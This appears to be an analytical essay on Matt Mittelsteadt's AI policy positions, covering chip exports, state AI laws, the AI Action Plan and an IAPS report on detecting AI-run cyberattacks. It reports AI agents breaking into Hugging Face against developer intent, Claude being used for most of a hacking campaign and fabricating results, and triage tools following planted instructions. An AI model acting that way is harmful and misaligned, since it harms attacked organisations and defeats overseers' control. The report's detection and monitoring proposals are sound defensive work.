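The post sounds very different from what Mittelsteadt had written about China earlier in the year. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and some politicians responded by trying to cut ties with China. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from Senator Hawley's office, describes a bill that would have banned AI imports from China and exports to it. Mittelsteadt wrote about DeepSeek in The Hill and in "The Risks of AI Isolationism", a *Digital Spirits* post of 21 March about "the unintended consequences" of banning DeepSeek or other foreign AI.

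Mittelsteadt could consistently oppose both a ban on Chinese software in America and the sale of American chips to China. An American who runs a Chinese model may take some risk with their data but gives the Chinese military no computing power. His objections to the Diffusion Rule also fit with the H200 post, since the comment's most pointed warning was about NATO allies. So he was mostly distinguishing between allies and an adversary.

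Some of his emphasis did change, however. In early 2025, he told Reason that "closing the door on all sorts of international trade opportunities" would cost American companies the revenue they needed for research. The reporter placed the remark beside criticism of chip limits on China, although Mittelsteadt was speaking about trade in general. His treatment of Nvidia's H20 chip is stronger evidence of a change. In May, he counted Nvidia's lost sales to China as a cost of export policy, but in December he opposed selling China a more powerful chip and did not discuss the revenue Nvidia would lose. He may have meant the H20 only as an example of an abrupt change in the rules. Even so, by December he gave security much more weight relative to revenue when the buyer was China, citing the cyberattack.

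### The argument against a patchwork of state laws

Within the United States, Mittelsteadt's main concern was that each state would write its own AI rules. Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations when Cato published his post "The Safety Risks of the Coming AI Regulatory Patchwork" on 24 June 2025. Stimson Center's *AI Regulation* notes that many supporters of the ban saw it as a stopgap until Congress could pass a federal law. Congress removed the ban from the budget bill, and states continued to regulate AI. According to Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), 38 states passed about 100 AI measures that year.

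In testimony to a committee of the Massachusetts legislature, Mittelsteadt argued that conflicting state AI laws could make consumers less safe. Opponents of state laws usually talk about the cost to companies instead.

His first point was about the transparency rules in many state bills, which would make companies disclose how their AI systems work or perform. Mittelsteadt agreed that this information is useful, but only if people can understand it. There are hundreds of definitions of AI, and new tests go out of date quickly, so states would probably define and measure it differently. A shopper in Fall River, on the border with Rhode Island, might see a service labelled as AI on one block and the same service without the label a few streets away. People who keep seeing conflicting safety ratings may stop reading them.

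Mittelsteadt's second point was that badly designed laws could keep people from using AI that would protect them. A 2024 cyberattack on the payments company Change Healthcare delayed chemotherapy and cost 12 Massachusetts hospitals about $24 million a day. He thought AI could find and repair many of the weaknesses that attackers exploit, and that attackers could reach systems elsewhere through a state that blocked these tools. Car crashes killed 44,762 people in the United States in 2023. According to figures from the driverless taxi company Waymo, its cars had 88 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers did. Mittelsteadt argued that people would not buy driverless cars if they could not legally take them into the next state.

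A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re, which Mittelsteadt also cited, supported Waymo's figures. The link to a patchwork of state laws is weaker, since most taxi rides stay within one state. A state rule could also make driverless cars safer, for example by keeping them off freeways until the company fixes a known fault.

The cybersecurity example has a similar gap, because a law that makes a large AI developer publish its safety plans does not stop a hospital from using AI to look for security flaws. Mittelsteadt showed that refusing useful AI can lead to deaths, but his examples count only against laws that restrict or delay it. He urged caution about "excessively burdensome" rules, which leaves open how many state laws fit that description.

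### The reply from defenders of state laws

Defenders of state laws tend to accept that a uniform rule is better if Congress will pass a good one. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) made this argument in June 2025 in a reply to three other critics of state regulation, Kevin Frazier, Alan Rozenshtein and Mittelsteadt's Mercatus co-author, Dean W. Ball. It agreed that uniformity probably improves the law on average, but said that such rules of thumb should not apply when they no longer serve their purpose. If Congress passes nothing, blocking state laws leaves no AI safety law to make uniform.

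Weinberg goes further in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, arguing that AI is too big and changes too fast for one legislature. In Weinberg's view, several states working at once will try more ideas, and Congress can set a minimum standard for dangers such as threats to national security, which states can add to. This approach works when companies can satisfy every state by following the strictest rule, but it does not help much when states require conflicting labels for the same product, which was Mittelsteadt's worry in Fall River.

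President Trump asked Congress for a single federal standard in November 2025 but did not get one. On 11 December, he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and made some broadband funding depend on states following a "minimally burdensome" national standard. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and a year later states still set most of the rules. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and that New York's law starts on 1 January 2027. Both make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A company that meets New York's deadline also meets California's. Texas instead banned certain intentional misuses of AI.

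State AI laws form a patchwork, but those on the most advanced models have been more alike than Mittelsteadt expected transparency rules to be. Congress has not replaced them with a single federal standard.

### The AI Action Plan

In early 2025, the White House asked for advice on what became its AI Action Plan. Mittelsteadt made two requests in March in *Comments of Matt Mittelsteadt in response to Request for Information*. The first was that the government not try to remove ideological bias from AI. He argued that no developer can test every answer a model might give, and that trying to satisfy officials would slow new releases. He added that customers who disliked one company's politics could choose another model.

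He also asked the administration to reconsider its tariffs because they would raise the price of steel for data centres and of materials such as gallium arsenide, which the United States had not produced since 1985. He gave the example of power transformers, which a data centre needs before it can open. American factories supplied only about 20 percent of demand, and buyers were already waiting 120 to 210 weeks. A tariff could not get new factories built in time to supply the data centres already under construction.

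Mittelsteadt liked much of the plan when it appeared in July 2025. In a statement from the Cato Institute, he praised its review of burdensome federal rules, its support for open-source AI and its attention to cyber defence. He welcomed its emphasis on diplomacy, since American companies needed foreign customers. He and Jennifer Huddleston discussed the plan in August on the Cato Podcast's *From Risk to Innovation* (2025).

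He said the plan's biggest mistake was using government purchasing to influence the ideology of AI models. He argued that customers abroad would not want models shaped by a foreign government's whims. That would be a real problem if companies changed the models they sell to everyone, though they could avoid it by making a separate version for the government.

He also objected to using federal AI grants to discourage state regulation, which he saw as an attempt to revive the failed moratorium. He wanted consistent national rules but did not think this approach would produce them. He predicted that the grants would probably be too small to change what states did, and that officials would choose projects for political reasons rather than merit. States have kept passing AI laws since then, even after the December order also put broadband money at stake.

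## AI-run cyberattacks and the move to IAPS

Until late 2025, Mittelsteadt, who has a master's degree in cybersecurity, wrote about AI and hacking mostly to argue that defenders needed more AI. He became much more worried about attackers after the Chinese hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. At IAPS, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) wrote *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, a report on how to notice AI-run attacks.

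### Early arguments for better defences

In mid-2024, the House of Representatives was considering the ENFORCE Act, a bipartisan bill to let the Commerce Department control exports of AI software as well as chips. Mittelsteadt criticised it in an article for The Hill, *For AI national security, improve but don't isolate cyber infrastructure*. He pointed out that the bill covered programs that search software for flaws, which are used by the engineers who fix the flaws as well as by hackers. It also covered maintenance and repair, so an American company might need a licence before it could help a foreign customer secure a system.

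Licences take time, and attackers start work as soon as they learn of a flaw. Mittelsteadt also argued that weak security abroad eventually harms Americans, because companies everywhere build on the same open-source code. His example was NotPetya, malicious software that Russia released in Ukraine in 2017. It disabled American hospitals, stalled a fifth of the world's shipping capacity and even infected Russia's state oil company. NotPetya shows how far an attack can spread, but it is weaker evidence about access to security tools. Three months before the attack, Microsoft had released a fix for a flaw that helped NotPetya spread, and many companies had not installed it.

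Mittelsteadt wanted Congress to spend money on defence instead, starting with the National Vulnerability Database and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, both short of staff. He thought AI was already changing how hackers worked but that this was "not yet a crisis".

A year later, he was still more hopeful than alarmed. In "AI's Trillion Dollar Cyber Opportunity", published in Digital Spirits and in a Cato version in mid-2025, he argued that human engineers had failed to contain cybercrime and that AI was the best hope of cutting its cost. The Cato version put that cost at $10.5 trillion a year, or 9 percent of global GDP. The figure comes from Cybersecurity Ventures, which publishes Cybercrime Magazine, where an excerpt of the Cato version appeared as *Seizing AI's Trillion Dollar Cyber Opportunity* (2025). Other estimates for 2025 were as low as $1.5 trillion, according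 to a Lawfare podcast. To save a trillion dollars, AI would have to prevent about a tenth of the damage on the high estimate, or two thirds on the low one.

### The Sputnik comparison

Anthropic announced on 13 November 2025 that the Chinese group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the attacks, and Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few attacks succeeded, partly because Claude sometimes made up its results. A month later, in *Never let a Good Sputnik Moment go to Waste*, Mittelsteadt compared the campaign to the first Soviet satellite, which could only send simple radio signals and had batteries that lasted three weeks. Much better satellites followed, and he expected AI attacks to improve in the same way. He also thought Washington had already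 lost interest, citing its decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

He also wrote that nobody had anticipated the attack, a claim that is hard to accept. A month before Anthropic's announcement, Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) had warned that AI agents were already hacking computers. It mentioned a DARPA contest in which AI systems found 54 new flaws in four hours of computing time. Irregular wrote in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that many practitioners had expected something like the Chinese campaign sooner or later.

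There are good reasons to be more sceptical of Anthropic's report than Mittelsteadt was. Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which sells AI and did not publish the technical traces that outside defenders would need to check its account. The 80 to 90 percent figure measures Claude's share of the work, which may be very different from its share of the skill. Irregular, a company that evaluates the security of AI models, noted that the hackers used familiar open-source tools and put their own effort into connecting them to Claude.

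Mittelsteadt conceded some of this in his footnotes. He thought the flaws Claude exploited were probably common, and he could not tell whether it had kept its work on different targets separate throughout. These doubts make the campaign less impressive technically. They weaken his worry about scale less, because simple attacks can cause a lot of harm if a model can run them against many targets at once.

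His claim that China was ahead of the United States in understanding AI hacking has less support. He cited Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that testers had thought could not run a mostly autonomous attack. That suggests one company underestimated its model, but it is little evidence of what American intelligence agencies knew, which they would be unlikely to publish.

### Volume, number of attackers and speed

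Mittelsteadt's main argument was that human limits had restricted hacking, because only so many people have the skills and each can attack only so many targets in a day. He expected AI to weaken these limits until computing power became the main constraint.

He used phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to steal passwords or money, as an example of what might happen to the volume of attacks. He wrote that, according to some reports, phishing had risen by over 4,151 percent since 2022. That number matches one from SlashNext, a company that sold protection against phishing and was also his source in 2024 for a rise of 1,265 percent. The figure is weak evidence because a company sees only the messages that reach its own customers, and ChatGPT may not have caused a rise that began when it appeared.

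He added that AI had raised the success rate of phishing from 12 to 54 percent. These figures match an experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues with about 100 participants, in which 12 percent clicked a link in a generic phishing email and 54 percent clicked one in a personalised email written by AI. But emails written by human experts also got 54 percent. So AI had made good phishing cheaper but no better than an expert's, which still supports Mittelsteadt's point about volume.

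He also thought that AI would let many more people carry out serious attacks. He cited ARTEMIS, an AI system that beat nine out of ten professional testers at finding and exploiting flaws in a live network. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* describes a small comparison, in which ten testers worked on one network at Stanford University and started with student accounts, so they did not have to break in from outside. Mittelsteadt also cited research from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which small models, given suitable supporting software, completed simulated attacks about half the time. Small models matter because people can often run them on their own computers, where no company monitors them. He acknowledged that Anthropic did monitor the model he named, Claude Haiku 3.5.

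Mittelsteadt argued that the speed of AI-run attacks would deprive defenders of the time they need to install fixes. Security teams cannot fix every flaw at once, so they start with the ones attackers are most likely to use soon. If AI can write a working attack within minutes of learning about a flaw, every flaw becomes urgent. He wrote that in the first half of 2025, 32 percent of exploits had appeared within 24 hours of the flaw's disclosure, and he feared that AI would push that share much higher.

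That figure appears to come from VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws known to be under attack. It is a better number than the one on phishing, but it is narrower than it seems. VulnCheck counted only flaws that attackers had exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. Its 32 percent also included flaws that attackers were using before anyone disclosed them, so defenders already had no time between disclosure and attack.

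Mittelsteadt again used NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in damage, as an example of speed, but it spread that fast in 2017 without AI. AI could instead speed up work that used to need a person's judgment, such as deciding which stolen files are valuable. He cited a finding by the security company Huntress that ransomware attackers spent over 70 percent of their time analysing and extracting data, though he noted that much of this was probably time spent transferring files.

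### How the forecast held up

In December 2025, Mittelsteadt predicted that serious hacking might be widely accessible within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found much the same the following June in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. An earlier study by RAND, where they work, had found that AI gave people no statistically significant help with hacking tasks, and that participants almost never completed the harder ones. With the AI available in April 2026, people without special expertise could do far more. Mittelsteadt's prediction was about right, although the models of 2025 had been less useful to beginners than he suggested.

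The models also improved as he expected. In April 2026, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues noted, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two models could complete a simulated 32-step intrusion without human help, though only on small, weakly defended networks. Made-up results also became less of a problem. In 2025, AI-written reports of nonexistent flaws had flooded programmes that pay for bug reports. By the following spring, the open-source project curl was receiving more reports of real flaws than it had before AI.

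There is less evidence about the volume of attacks. Palisade Research, which runs a decoy server to attract AI hackers, had recorded over 21 million connection attempts by early 2026 and confirmed only three as coming from AI agents. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that in February of that year, researchers discovered that hackers had used Claude and OpenAI's models together against the Mexican government and water utilities. They also cite a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks that AI let attackers probe hundreds of targets at once. Lawfare reported that in June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Lawfare columnist Tom Uren agreed, arguing that freely available models had caught up with the most advanced ones.

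The Chinese group's reliance on familiar tools is consistent with Mittelsteadt's argument about scale, which did not require new kinds of attack. But it weakens the comparison with Sputnik, because the Soviet Union had launched something that no other country had, whereas the Chinese group ran an American model with tools that anyone could download.

### From Cato to IAPS

Mittelsteadt was still at Cato in August 2025, when he appeared on its podcast, and had joined IAPS by spring 2026. He does not seem to have explained the move publicly. His IAPS profile mentions the Cato fellowship but not why it ended, and no issue of Digital Spirits from that period is about his leaving.

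IAPS was a natural place to work on AI-run cyberattacks. Its list of publications includes reports on using AI to test the defences of hospitals and public utilities, and on decoys that catch a company's own AI agents misbehaving. The list does not name their authors, so the detection report and the launch post of *The Attack Surface* remain the clearest record of his work there. IAPS also shares his view of the H200, and one of the listed reports recommends limiting licences to export the chip. But nothing he has published suggests that he left Cato over a disagreement.

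### Why detection may fall behind

Mittelsteadt and Jam Kraprayoon led the research for *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, a paper with seven authors published in May 2026. An offensive cyber agent is an AI system that carries out many steps of a cyberattack with little human direction. The authors give priority to detection because nobody can investigate or disrupt an attack without noticing it first, but they accept that governments should also slow the spread of dangerous tools, strengthen likely targets and disrupt attackers.

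They also rely on modelling by Andrew Lohn of CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Mittelsteadt's arms control brief. The modelling suggests that even modest improvements in detection sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success. An agent that fails at one layer of defence will try again, and each attempt gives defenders another chance to catch it. The logic is sound, but the result comes from a model and may not hold on a real network.

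Security software mostly looks for traces of earlier attacks or for behaviour that is unusual on a particular network. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI agents to vary too much for old traces to be reliable, and to resemble the legitimate agents that companies increasingly use. A campaign may also use several companies' models, so that no single company sees enough of it to piece it together. Anthropic could do so with the 2025 campaign because it saw so much of the work. Many sophisticated attacks at once could also overwhelm the people who check alerts. Tariq and colleagues, whom the report cites, found that security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67 percent unread.

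### Five proposed defences

The paper's most ambitious proposal is to give each AI agent a digital credential showing who runs it and what it may do, with a registry to confirm that the credential is valid. In one example, a hospital's agent submits a claim to an insurer and then starts requesting the patient's old records. The insurer can see that this goes beyond the agent's permitted task, block it and call the hospital, which discovers that someone has hijacked the agent.

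AI companies would have to issue these IDs, and organisations that deal with agents would need systems to read them. Standards bodies would have to choose a common format, since dozens of incompatible ones are already in development. The authors doubt that this will happen voluntarily, so they want governments to consider requiring IDs in critical infrastructure, starting with finance and healthcare, or paying organisations to adopt them. They urge officials to specify who is covered, citing *Critical Risks*, Mittelsteadt's Mercatus brief on how loosely the law defines critical infrastructure. Finance and healthcare are still a large part of the economy, and a mandate would affect many small clinics as well as big banks.

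The main limitation is that an attacker who runs a model privately will usually have no ID to show. According to the paper, knowing which agents are legitimate still has some value, because defenders can then look harder at the rest. But a hijacked agent may have a valid ID, and detailed records of who runs each agent could conflict with privacy law.

Agent honeypots are decoys, such as fake servers or passwords, that no legitimate user has reason to touch, so an alert from one is very likely to be real. They also let researchers study what AI attackers do outside a laboratory. The paper recommends that existing honeypot operators start recording agent activity, and that governments and philanthropists pay for better designs. It acknowledges that a honeypot catches only attackers who come across it, that some will recognise the trap, and that a badly isolated one can give attackers a way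 into the real network. Palisade's low count has similar limits, since its server mostly attracted opportunistic scans and could detect only fully autonomous agents.

To cope with the extra alerts, the authors want AI companies to work with defenders on tools that sort alerts and explain which ones matter. In one controlled test, analysts with AI help finished investigations more accurately and 45 to 61 percent faster, but few independent tests have been done in real security teams. They warn that an AI tool might dismiss a real attack, follow instructions planted by an attacker, or reduce accuracy along with the number of alerts. They recommend giving such tools more freedom only as they prove reliable, especially in power stations and factories, where a broken machine rather than a hacker may have set off an alarm.

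The last two proposals are for sharing information. An industry group or standards body would write a common format for AI companies to report attacks. Companies and governments would also set up an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, where AI and cloud companies could pool what they see and coordinate a response. The exchange addresses campaigns that use several companies' models. Its success would depend on competitors' willingness to share, and the authors expect privacy law and gaps in membership to limit it.

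### Rogue agents and open models

The report treated attacks by AI agents outside human control as a more speculative danger. In July 2026, two months after the report appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. IAPS called this the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and completing an attack against its developer's intentions. The report had suggested placing honeypots around things that such agents might seek, including computing power and login details, and the incident makes that proposal look more urgent.

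IDs and the exchange work best when an identifiable company runs the model, but attackers can also run open models on their own machines. The authors acknowledged that no provider can monitor such attacks, and noted that an open model, GLM-5.1, had outscored some closed ones on a test of analysing software flaws in April 2026. Honeypots and alert tools would still work, because they run on the defender's network.

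Putting detection first will not suit every organisation. Mittelsteadt himself thought the Chinese group had probably exploited common flaws, so a hospital with a small budget should probably install its updates before it buys a honeypot. Detection matters more for attacks that get past basic defences, and for governments that need to know how common AI attacks are.
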